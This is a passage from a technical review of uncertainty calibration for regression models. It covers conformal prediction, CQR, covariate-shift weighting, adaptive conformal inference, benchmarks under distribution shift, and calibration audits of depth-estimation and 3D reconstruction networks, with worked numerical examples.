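Suppose a distance model has these 19 calibration errors, in metres: 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.4, 4.1 and 6.5. For a 90% interval, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 4.1 m. A new prediction of 45 m gets an interval from 40.9 m to 49.1 m. If the largest error had been 65 m instead of 6.5 m, the interval would be the same, because its width depends only on the 18th smallest error.

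The method works because the new case is of the same kind as the other 19, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. The interval contains the true distance if the new error is among the 18 smallest, which happens with a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

The same reasoning gives the minimum number of calibration cases for each coverage level. For 90% coverage with eight calibration cases, *k* would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 99% interval at least 99, and a 99.9% interval at least 999.

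These intervals have the same width for a clear image and a foggy one. Romano, Patterson and Candès addressed this in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Their method, CQR, starts with a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile for each input, such as 5% and 95%. For each calibration case, it calculates a score from the predicted interval [*l*, *u*] and the true value *y*:

$$E = \max(l-y,\; y-u)$$

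The score is positive if the true value lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. CQR takes the *k*-th smallest score and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If that score is 1.4 m, an interval of 40–50 m for a clear image becomes 38.6–51.4 m, and one of 36–56 m for a foggy image becomes 34.6–57.4 m. If it is negative, the intervals narrow. CQR thus corrects the overall coverage while keeping the model's differences in interval width between inputs.

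An engineer can also divide each error by σ before sorting. This gives a multiplier for σ, as the simplest correction does, but one chosen to give the right coverage at one probability level.

### What the guarantee covers

For a new case with input $X_{n+1}$ and true value $Y_{n+1}$, split conformal prediction guarantees:

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the errors, so it holds even for a bad model, although the intervals will be wide.

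The probability is an average over inputs, since no method can guarantee coverage for each input without further assumptions. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. If a set of 19 cases happens to contain unusually small errors, all intervals based on it will be too narrow. Across sets of this size, long-run coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is just under one point.

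The coverage guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a quantity exceeds a limit. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the properties of steel and has to estimate the chance that a batch meets a minimum strength. It divides the half-width of a 90% conformal interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, and assumes the errors are Gaussian and centred on the prediction. The paper makes clear that the interval alone doesn't determine this chance.

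### A comparison on 57 datasets

In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) compared these corrections on 57 tables of 135 to 50,000 examples each, 12 from UCI and the rest from two newer collections. They split each table at random five times, with 65% of the rows for training, 10% for validation, 15% for recalibration and 10% for testing. They trained three kinds of small neural network. Two predicted a mixture of three Gaussians, one trained with NLL and the other with CRPS, and the third predicted 64 quantiles.

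The main metric was the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), a version of Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration score that averages the absolute gaps instead of summing their squares. The team also reported CRPS, NLL and sharpness. Before any correction, PCE was high on many tables, but it is unclear how many. For the mixture network trained with NLL, the paper reports that a test for miscalibration gave a p-value of zero on most of the 57 tables, but also that the test was significant on only 11. These statements can't both be right, because a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests.

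The team then tried eight corrections. CQR and three versions of quantile relabelling adjust a model after training. The other four are regularization methods, which add a penalty for miscalibration during training. The adjustments after training gave a significantly lower PCE than regularization for all three kinds of network. Combining both kinds of correction did not significantly improve calibration further and tended to worsen the other scores.

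Dheur and Ben Taieb explain the result by proving that quantile relabelling is identical to a form of conformal prediction, and inherits its guarantee, if the engineer divides by *n* + 1 instead of *n* when calculating the share of held-out values below each quantile. The result is also less surprising because PCE measures exactly what relabelling corrects, and random splits satisfy the condition of the guarantee. The study is good evidence that the corrections work on new data from the same source, but PCE does not measure whether σ is right for particular inputs.

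The corrections also had drawbacks. For the two mixture networks, adjusting after training gave a worse CRPS than regularization, partly because the team had limited how far regularization could worsen CRPS on the validation data. The simplest version of relabelling produced an infinite NLL, because it turns a smooth distribution into a step function with no density between the steps. A smoothed version largely avoided this. Recalibrating on the training data, which leaves more data for the model, made predictions sharper but clearly less well calibrated.

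### Eight image datasets with changed conditions

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests what happens when new data come from a different source. Its benchmark has eight image datasets, two synthetic and six real. Each synthetic dataset has two additional variants, for a total of twelve datasets. The images are 64 × 64 pixels, and each has a single number as its target.

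Five of the ten methods always give an interval: split conformal prediction, quantile regression, a network that predicts a Gaussian, an ensemble of five such networks, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks. All use the same 34-layer image network. The team adjusted every method's 90% intervals on validation images with the CQR procedure, so coverage on those images was exactly 90%. They then measured coverage on the test images and averaged it over five trained models or ensembles.

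| Dataset | Target | Training and validation images → test images | Coverage, five standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Number of cells (synthetic) | No change | 90–91% |
| Cells-Tails | Number of cells (synthetic) | 50–150 cells → 1–200 cells | 50–59% |
| Cells-Gap | Number of cells (synthetic) | 1–50 and 150–200 cells → 1–200 cells | 64–71% |
| ChairAngle | Angle of a chair (synthetic) | No change | 90–91% |
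| ChairAngle-Tails | Angle of a chair (synthetic) | 15–75° → 0–90° | 61–66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | Angle of a chair (synthetic) | 0–30° and 60–90° → 0–90° | 66–75% |
| AssetWealth | Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries → others | 82–87% |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left ventricle | After contraction → before contraction | 60–80% |
| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour area in a brain scan | Scans split at random | 87–89% |
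| SkinLesionPixels | Area of a skin lesion | Austria → Australia | 71–82% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Some hospitals → others | 55–84% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | Area of buildings from the air | Two US cities → rural Austria | 64–81% |

Without a change in conditions, all five methods were almost perfectly calibrated on the synthetic images. On Cells-Tails, the best method, the Gaussian ensemble, reached only 59% coverage. If the test images are spread evenly from 1 to 200 cells, about half have counts within the training range. At 90% coverage, that half would contribute 45 of the 59 percentage points, leaving coverage below 30% on the other half. No standard method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets.

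No method had the highest coverage on every dataset. On heart volume, split conformal prediction had the lowest coverage (60%) and the Gaussian ensemble the highest (80%), although the ensemble's intervals were narrower on the validation images. Unlike fixed-width intervals, the ensemble's can widen on unfamiliar images. On cell nuclei the order reversed, with 84% for split conformal prediction and 55% for the Gaussian ensemble, and the team could not explain why.

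The small shortfall on brain tumours probably has a different cause. The 6,252 test images are slices from fewer than 100 scans, and slices of the same brain resemble each other. The effective number of independent cases is therefore much smaller than the number of images, and chance differences between patients could account for one to three points. Video frames from a single drive would have the same problem.

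Some of the changes are harsher than a hospital would face. A developer would be unlikely to train a heart-volume model only on contracted hearts and then use it on relaxed ones. The network design dates from 2015, and larger pre-trained networks may do better. But the changes of country and hospital are realistic, and similar ones will occur when models are in use. The team also found it hard to predict which changes would do the most damage. When they replaced the Austrian test images of buildings with images from Vienna or from a county in Washington State, they saw no clear trend in coverage.

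### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

The other five methods add a measure of an image's unfamiliarity to the Gaussian network or its ensemble, and give no prediction when that measure exceeds a threshold that would reject 5% of the validation images. The most successful measure fits a mixture of Gaussians to the network's internal representation of the training images, and rejects a new image if its representation has a low density under that mixture. The table shows results for the single Gaussian network.

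| Dataset | Coverage without abstaining | Coverage on answered images | Share of images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% | 65% |

On the synthetic datasets, abstaining restored coverage to about 90%, but left between a third and half of the images in the four changed variants without a prediction. Abstaining helped little on real images. The heart-volume model rejected 29% of test images, far more than the 5% expected for familiar ones, so it did detect the change, but coverage on the remaining images was almost as low as before. With the ensemble, rejecting 35% of the heart images raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

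Abstaining sometimes made coverage worse. When the team rejected the heart images on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, coverage of the rest fell from 80% to 76%. A plausible reason is that the rejected images also had the widest intervals, which were the most likely to contain the true volume. The team suggests that real images may need a better model of which inputs are familiar. However, an interval can be adequate for an unusual image and far too narrow for an ordinary-looking one.

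### Shifts and the question of adoption

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), an older benchmark, had already covered changed conditions on a much larger scale. It has two regression tasks and a translation task, with data mostly from the Russian technology company Yandex. The weather task has 10 million rows, and models predict air temperature from 123 measurements and forecasts. They train on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test data come from snowy and polar climates in May to July. The driving task has 600,000 scenes, each with five seconds of traffic to observe and five to predict. Models train on scenes from Moscow in dry weather and are tested on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including in rain and snow.

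Malinin and colleagues scored uncertainty mainly with retention curves. The tester replaces the model's predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the remaining error. A small area under the curve means the model is accurate, its uncertainty identifies the worst predictions, or both. The score uses only the order of the uncertainties, so it doesn't measure calibration. It suits a system that refers its most uncertain cases to a human.

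Average errors rose with the shift, from an RMSE of 1.52 °C on familiar weather to 2.37 °C on shifted weather for an ensemble of ten models. The study also helps to explain the weak results of abstaining on real images. Disagreement between the ensemble's members separated shifted from familiar weather better than total variance did, scoring 80% against 66%, where chance is 50%. Total variance was slightly better at finding predictions with large errors. In the driving task, the uncertainty scores separated shifted from familiar data barely better than chance.

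Gustafsson and colleagues pointed out that Shifts has only two regression datasets, and that its evaluation covered only ensembles and left out calibration. Their own benchmark has not become a standard either, and there is little sign of others using it. Shifts has been used more, but without a fixed score. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) used the weather data soon after its release in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, and proposed different metrics. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the driving data to test whether a method can detect a shift, which is a different task from predicting the size of an error.

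Other researchers make their own tests. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) reused the UCI tables on Boston house prices, concrete and wine, with a clustering algorithm dividing each into two dissimilar groups, one mainly for training and the other for testing. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, assembled seven new tests from public engineering data. In reviewing earlier work, they mention neither Shifts nor Gustafsson and colleagues, and say that studies of graded shift have dealt with classification. Even without shift, few studies compare the many methods of conformal regression in a unified way, as Bao, Colombo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review and Comparative Analysis of Univariate Conformal Regression Methods*.

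### Weighting past errors for a known shift

Conformal researchers have long known that their guarantee fails when conditions change. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They give each calibration error a weight proportional to how much more common its input is in use than in the calibration data:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

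Suppose 90% of calibration cases are vehicles in daylight, with an error standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 10% are pedestrians at night, with an error standard deviation of 1.28 m. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives 90% intervals of about ±0.94 m. If the car then meets both groups equally often, coverage falls to 74%. Weighting each calibration case by its group's new share divided by its old share (0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for vehicles and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for pedestrians) widens the interval to ±1.645 m and returns average coverage to 90%. Coverage for pedestrians is still only 80%, because the guarantee applies only to the average across both groups.

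The weighted guarantee has three demanding conditions. First, the change must be a covariate shift, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as a change in how often each input occurs while the distribution of the true value for a given input stays the same. A new lens that makes every obstacle look nearer breaks this condition. Second, the engineer must know the weights. In practice, engineers estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs collected in use, which requires a sample of the new inputs but not their true values. Third, every kind of input met in use must also occur in the calibration data, because weighting can't make up for missing cases.

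Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that this makes coverage more variable, and describes a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the driving example, 1,000 weighted calibration cases provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves a lower limit on calibration error that grows with the average squared weight, so some loss remains even if the engineer knows the weights exactly.

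The loss in effective sample size can be smaller than older theory suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a rare group has a weight of about 21 and all other cases about 0.99. For 1,000 cases, bounds based on the largest weight imply an effective sample size of only 48, whereas the rule of thumb gives about 830.

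### Weighted intervals on engineering data

Lawal and colleagues tested how well this remedy works by comparing twelve methods at three levels of shift. They used 95% intervals and tuned every method only on data from the original conditions. The mildest level is an ordinary random split. At the middle level, the new data are skewed towards one end of the range of a physical variable, such as air temperature at a power plant, but still overlap the old data. At the hardest level, the new data do not overlap the old in five of the seven datasets. In one of these, the model must predict the strength of concrete older than any it was trained on. The other two datasets involve a new type of fault in jet engines and an air-quality sensor that runs from autumn into winter.

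With random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. At the hardest level, the eleven methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The study detected no systematic difference in their ranks, but with seven datasets it could have missed small or moderate differences.

The weighted version of CQR kept coverage near 95% where it gave a finite interval, but it gave none for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the five datasets without overlap. This happens because the method includes the new case's own weight in the total. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the calibration data can't support a finite 95% interval. The share of cases without a finite interval was just as high with exact weights as with estimated ones, so a better classifier wouldn't reduce that share.

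Refusing to answer is a sound response to conditions that the data don't cover, as long as the system can do something else, such as slow down. But it isn't fully reliable. On concrete, the weighted method covered only 67% of the few cases it answered. Lawal and colleagues also found that the method can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and true values, because it uses only the inputs.

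Other methods also failed. Intervals from decision trees stopped changing beyond the training range because a tree gives the same output for every value past its last split. Gaussian processes, which normally become less certain away from the data, sometimes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range. Ensembles reported more uncertainty where errors were larger, but understated both the uncertainty and the errors.

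Tuning on the original data did not help under hard shift either. Gains on validation data from the original conditions were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with gains at the hardest level of shift. Even at the middle level, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

*SteelAgent* reports a larger failure with ordinary CQR. On a data source left out entirely until testing, 90% intervals for tensile strength had 37.6% coverage, 52.4 percentage points below target. According to the paper, even a wide interval offers little assurance for a new source.

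### Adjusting the error rate during use

If true values arrive during use, a system can correct its intervals as it goes and doesn't need to know how conditions have changed. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The system builds each interval with a working error rate α*ₜ*, which it updates after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

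Here α is the target error rate, err*ₜ* is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

Adding up the updates over *T* predictions gives the long-run error rate:

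$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working rate can't fall much below zero, because once it is negative the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss. If the rate starts at 0.1, at most about 11% of the first 1,000 intervals can miss, however conditions change. Unlike the ordinary guarantee, this limit doesn't require the data to be exchangeable.

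The coverage guarantee is an average over time, so misses can cluster. If a car drives into fog and every interval starts to miss, a step size γ of 0.01 allows up to twelve misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. A γ of 0.05 allows only three, but makes the widths fluctuate more in steady conditions. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès explain that the right step size depends on how quickly conditions change, which the user rarely knows in advance. They also concede that much of their earlier theory relied on a fixed model and a fixed set of reference errors, although a system facing a shift should update both.

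The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A temperature forecaster has it within a day, but a car with only cameras may never get an accurate measurement of the distance to an obstacle. Lawal and colleagues' results don't apply to online adjustment, since their methods receive no true values from the new conditions. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore much stronger on the limits of weighting than on how well online adjustment works in safety-critical use.

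## Uncertainty in depth perception

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the surface at each pixel of a single camera image. It appeals to makers of cars and robots because cameras cost much less than lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and give denser images. But a single image doesn't determine distance, so the network must rely on what it has learned about the usual size and layout of things. This makes serious errors more likely than with methods that triangulate from several views. A σ for each pixel could show the rest of the system where the prediction is unreliable. Most evaluations check only whether σ is larger where the error is larger, but two recent studies measured the size of σ and usually found it wrong.

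### How a network learns depth and σ

A depth network outputs a map with one distance per pixel, and developers can add a second output channel for σ. If the training images come with lidar measurements, the network can learn both by minimizing the Gaussian NLL. Among pixels that look alike to the network, this loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error, so it pushes σ towards the right size in metres, at least on the training images.

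Lidar measurements are expensive to collect, so many networks learn from images alone, a method known as self-supervision. Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared ways of adding uncertainty to such networks. Training uses two images of the same scene, either from a pair of cameras or from one moving camera:

1. The network predicts a depth for every pixel of the first image.
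2. From these depths and the relative position of the cameras, the software calculates where each surface point appears in the second image.
3. It copies the colours from those places to build a reconstruction of the first image.
4. The loss measures how much the reconstruction differs from the real first image.

A common version of the loss compares the real image *I* with the reconstruction $\tilde I$ at each pixel:

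$$F = 0.85\cdot\frac{1-\text{SSIM}(\tilde I, I)}{2} + 0.15\cdot\bigl|\tilde I-I\bigr|$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, equals 1 if the two images have the same local brightness, contrast and structure. A correct depth map normally gives a good reconstruction, so the network learns depth without measured distances.

To add uncertainty, developers can give the network a second output *u* and change the loss to *F*/*u* + ln *u*, where *F* is the mismatch between the reconstruction and the real image. For a given *F*, this loss is lowest when *u* = *F*, so the network learns to predict the mismatch. This helps training by reducing the weight of pixels that no depth can reconstruct well, but *u* isn't a length, and nothing in the loss compares it with an error in metres.

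Image mismatch can understate or overstate depth error. On a blank white wall, almost any depth estimate selects a pixel of the right colour, so the mismatch is small even if the depth is far off. On a shiny car, the mismatch can be large even if the depth is correct. Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023) point out in *MonoProb* that even a perfect depth map can give a poor reconstruction when brightness changes, surfaces are reflective or detail is very fine.

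Even where the mismatch comes entirely from wrong depth, the same mismatch in pixels corresponds to a larger depth error at greater distances. If two cameras are 0.5 m apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, an object at distance *d* metres shifts by 350/*d* pixels between the images, which is 35 pixels at 10 m and 7 pixels at 50 m. If the network's depth implies a shift that is one pixel too small, the depth error is 0.3 m at 10 m and 8.3 m at 50 m.

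Training on video from one moving camera can't teach a network absolute distance, because the reconstruction stays the same if the network doubles both every depth and its estimate of how far the camera moved. Testers usually multiply all the depths in an image by one factor, chosen so that their median matches the lidar median. This removes any scale error common to the whole image before errors are measured. A car without lidar can't make the same correction, so its errors may be larger than the published ones.

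### Two ways of expressing σ in metres

Poggi and colleagues' own method, self-teaching, avoids using image mismatch to estimate uncertainty. They first train a network on images alone, then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's depths and predict a σ for the difference. This σ has the same units as depth, but it measures disagreement with the first network. If both networks place a parked lorry 5 m too far away, nothing in the second network's training pushes it to predict a large σ for the lorry.

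Marsal and colleagues' MonoProb predicts a Gaussian distribution of depth at each pixel. During training, it takes nine depths from each distribution, reconstructs the image with each, and compares the weighted average of the reconstructions with the real image. Here σ is a spread in depth, but the network still learns whichever spread brings the average reconstruction closest to the real image. Training the network to output σ directly failed, giving an RMSE of 12.0 m, compared with 3.9 m when it predicted σ as a fraction of the depth. A variant, self-distillation, adds a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's distributions.

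### The area under the sparsification error curve

The standard test of σ in depth estimation is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). Sparsification means removing pixels, most uncertain first, and tracking the average error of those that remain. If σ is informative, this average should fall quickly. The tester then repeats the procedure with the pixels in order of their true error, which gives the fastest possible fall. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so lower is better, and zero means σ puts the pixels in the order of their true error.

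Suppose an image has five pixels:

| Pixel | Stated σ | True error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | 4 m |
| B | 4 m | 10 m |
| C | 2 m | 2 m |
| D | 1.5 m | 3 m |
| E | 1 m | 1 m |

Removal by σ starts with A, although B has the largest error. Removal by true error takes B first, then A, D and C.

| Pixels removed | Mean remaining error, removal by σ | Mean remaining error, removal by true error | Difference |
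|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 4 m | 0 |
| 1 | 4 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 3 | 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 | 1 m | 1 m | 0 |

Each pixel is a fifth of the image, so with straight lines between the points, the area under the difference curve is 0.2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.4 m.

If the network halves every σ, the five values become 2.5, 2, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 m. The order of removal doesn't change, so the second table stays the same and AUSE is still 0.4 m, but the median ratio of error to σ rises from 1 to 2. Any other transformation that keeps the order, such as squaring every σ, also leaves AUSE unchanged.

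A companion score, the area under the random gain (AURG), measures how much better the order is than a random one. In the example, removing pixels at random leaves the average error at 4 m, and AURG is 1.1 m. Ordering by σ therefore gives 1.1/(1.1 + 0.4), or 73%, of the improvement that a perfect order would give. A negative AURG means that ordering by σ is worse than ordering at random.

### How the score spread

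Ilg and colleagues introduced AUSE in 2018 in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, a paper on predicting how each pixel moves between two video frames. Two years later, Poggi and colleagues applied it to monocular depth using KITTI, a public dataset of about 42,000 images from 61 driving scenes with lidar measurements. They removed 2% of the pixels at a time and included distances of up to 80 m. Marsal and colleagues later used the same test. The table shows AUSE and AURG for the RMSE, averaged over images.

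| Method | Video training: AUSE | Video training: AURG | Stereo training: AUSE | Stereo training: AURG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 3.98 | −0.74 | 2.29 | 0.96 |
| Dropout | 2.57 | 0.94 | 6.16 | −2.17 |
| Predicted image mismatch (*u*) | 2.56 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| Self-teaching | 2.01 | 1.27 | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| MonoProb | 0.72 | 2.56 | 0.66 | 2.66 |
| MonoProb with self-distillation | 0.33 | 2.88 | 0.35 | 2.92 |

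The ensemble trained on video ranked pixels worse than chance, although ensembles often do well elsewhere. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale. Each network may settle on its own scale, so part of their disagreement may only reflect that difference. When Poggi and colleagues trained the networks on stereo pairs, with a known distance between the cameras, the ensemble's ranking became informative.

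An advantage of AUSE is that it lets researchers compare quantities with different units. The predicted image mismatch *u* had the best AUSE of Poggi and colleagues' four methods in the table under stereo training. This makes *u* useful for finding bad pixels, but *u* isn't in metres, so a good AUSE implies little about the size of the errors.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön had pointed out the weakness by 2020, in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. Kim and Huang summarize it by saying that a model can have a perfect AUSE while its σ is consistently too small. Marsal and colleagues add that AUSE treats each image separately. If a network adds 10 m to every σ in one image, the order within that image stays the same, but its σ values are no longer comparable with those in the next image.

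### Attempts to score the size of σ

Marsal and colleagues proposed two scores that depend on the size of the predicted uncertainty, σ. Absolute relative uncertainty (ARU) is the average gap between σ and the absolute error, divided by the true depth. Root mean square uncertainty (RMSU) is the root mean square of the same gap, without the division. MonoProb did better than self-teaching on both scores, with an ARU of 0.064 against 0.074 after training on video.

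ARU and RMSU are both lowest when σ is too small. The absolute error of a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation *s* has a median of 0.67*s* and a mean of 0.80*s*. If all pixels have the same depth and the same *s*, ARU is lowest when σ equals the median and RMSU when σ equals the mean. A network can therefore improve its scores by understating its standard deviation by 20% to 33%. Whether σ is too small depends partly on its definition. Marsal and colleagues want it to estimate the expected error, but they also describe it as a standard deviation, and software that treats it as one would be overconfident. When Kim and Huang multiplied MonoProb's σ by a constant fitted to lidar data, its typical size became much more accurate, yet ARU and RMSU both got worse by about 30%.

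Normalizing σ before the test also removes its size. In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) obtain uncertainty from networks that are already trained. Their method compares a network's predictions for an image and a slightly altered copy, such as its mirror image, and calculates how strongly the difference depends on the network's internal features. The result is a gradient, so it has no natural size in metres. The team also compares errors with uncertainties in bins, which could reveal a wrong size, but according to Kim and Huang, the team first rescales both to the same range.

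### Depth Anything V2

Larger networks trained on far more data have replaced most of these models, but researchers have often tested the newer networks' uncertainty in the same way. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added five uncertainty methods to Depth Anything V2, which was trained on synthetic images and a very large set of real photographs. They fine-tuned it to predict depth in metres on four datasets: indoor rooms, city streets, aerial photographs and household objects.

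A prediction counted as accurate if it was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and a pixel counted as certain if its uncertainty was below the median for that image. One of the scores was the share of inaccurate pixels that were uncertain. Since half of each image is always uncertain, random uncertainty estimates would score about 50%.

Training with the Gaussian NLL gave the best uncertainty estimates on three of the datasets. On the indoor images, with the largest network, it marked 91% of inaccurate pixels as uncertain. Another method, learned confidence, marked only 27%, which is worse than chance because it marked half of all pixels as uncertain. On the aerial photographs, the Gaussian method marked only 24% to 29% of inaccurate pixels as uncertain, also worse than chance. The team suggests that the large distances in these photographs greatly increased the loss, and it had deliberately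 kept the training settings unchanged.

The Gaussian method also adds little computation. The largest network took 57 ms per image with or without it, but 570 ms with dropout, which needed ten predictions per image. Dropout would probably be too slow for a car that must react to each new frame.

These results only show how well the methods rank pixels by uncertainty, because halving every σ in an image would also halve the median and leave the same pixels on each side of it. The study gives good reason to prefer the Gaussian method for marking doubtful regions in familiar settings. It doesn't show whether pixels with a σ of 3 m typically have errors of about 3 m.

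### What the confidence of a 3D reconstruction model means

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, measured size directly. The models they studied take one or more images and predict a point in 3D space for every pixel, along with a confidence *C*. Developers did not design *C* as an uncertainty in the first place. It is a weight in the training loss:

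$$L = \sum_i \bigl(C_i\,e_i - \alpha\ln C_i\bigr)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and true points for pixel *i*, and α is a constant that the developers choose. The first term makes high confidence costly where the error is large, and the second rewards high confidence everywhere. The derivative with respect to *Cᵢ* is *eᵢ* − α/*Cᵢ*, so the loss is lowest when *Cᵢ* = α/*eᵢ*. The network can't know each error in advance, and the best it can do is use the average error of pixels that look alike to it. Deng and colleagues therefore convert confidence into uncertainty with:

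$$\hat\sigma_i = \frac{\alpha}{C_i}$$

Strictly, $\hat\sigma$ is an expected error rather than a standard deviation. For example, if α is 0.2, a confidence of 4 corresponds to an expected error of 0.05. Training normally divides the true points by their average distance from the origin before calculating the loss, so an error of 0.05 means 0.5 m in a scene with an average distance of 10 m. The network's output function also keeps *C* above 1, so $\hat\sigma$ cannot exceed α, however bad the prediction.

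### An audit of seven models

Deng and colleagues tested seven published models on 13 datasets, including KITTI, indoor scans and rendered scenes. Six of the models give two separate outputs for 3D points, and one model couldn't run on one dataset, so the tests covered 168 combinations of output and dataset and about 28 billion pixels.

The predicted uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ was usually higher where the error was larger. The median rank correlation between the two within an image was 0.43, and 166 of the 168 settings reached the team's low threshold of 0.10. But in half of the settings, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of images, and in the worst setting, on 44%.

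The size of $\hat\sigma$ was much less accurate, off by a factor of 2.4 in the median setting. The team also sorted pixels into 14 bins by confidence and tested whether each bin's average ratio of error to $\hat\sigma$ was clearly more than 10% away from 1. For the five models trained on measured or rendered geometry, this was true of 1,224 bins, and $\hat\sigma$ was too small in all of them.

| Model | Error ÷ $\hat\sigma$, least confident pixels | Error ÷ $\hat\sigma$, most confident pixels | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals |
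|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.26 | 3.22 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 1.67 | 3.19 | 50% |
| CUT3R | 1.99 | 7.62 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 2.31 | 6.08 | 40% |
| MASt3R | 2.14 | 15.24 | 29% |

The figures are medians over the datasets. The models were most overconfident where they were most confident, which is worst for a system that keeps only high-confidence points. Their errors grew with $\hat\sigma$, but too slowly. Across all settings, doubling $\hat\sigma$ typically raised the average error by only about 57%.

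The sixth model, StreamVGGT, helps to explain the cause. Its developers trained it to copy the output of another network. Deng and colleagues found that its confidence was calibrated to that network's output, with 90% coverage for its 90% intervals, but its errors against the true geometry were 2.2 times $\hat\sigma$. For the seventh model, VGGT, the developers hadn't published α, so Deng and colleagues had to assume a value and left the model's bins out of the total.

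Longer training would not solve the problem. When DUSt3R was trained further with the same loss on a dataset its developers had used, the ratio of error to $\hat\sigma$ fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates, then stayed between 0.91 and 1.12. In a separate experiment, a newly trained confidence output was calibrated on its training images but overconfident on others. For St4RTrack, the ratio was 0.98 on scenes from its training data but 6.05 on unseen scenes from the same datasets. These results suggest that the confidence reflects the errors the model makes during training, which are smaller than those it makes afterwards.

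Training a model to estimate uncertainty differently doesn't guarantee that its estimates will be the right size either. The team also tested Marigold, which produces ten different predictions per image and uses their disagreement as its uncertainty. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true depth for only 17% to 41% of pixels. UniDepth v2 predicts its own error directly, and its error estimates were 3 to 34 times too large.

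### The two-constant repair

Multiplying every $\hat\sigma$ by one number can't remove an error that grows with confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore fit a curve with two constants, *a* and *b*. Written in terms of the confidence, their correction is:

$$\hat\sigma' = e^{a}\,C^{\,1-b}\,\hat\sigma$$

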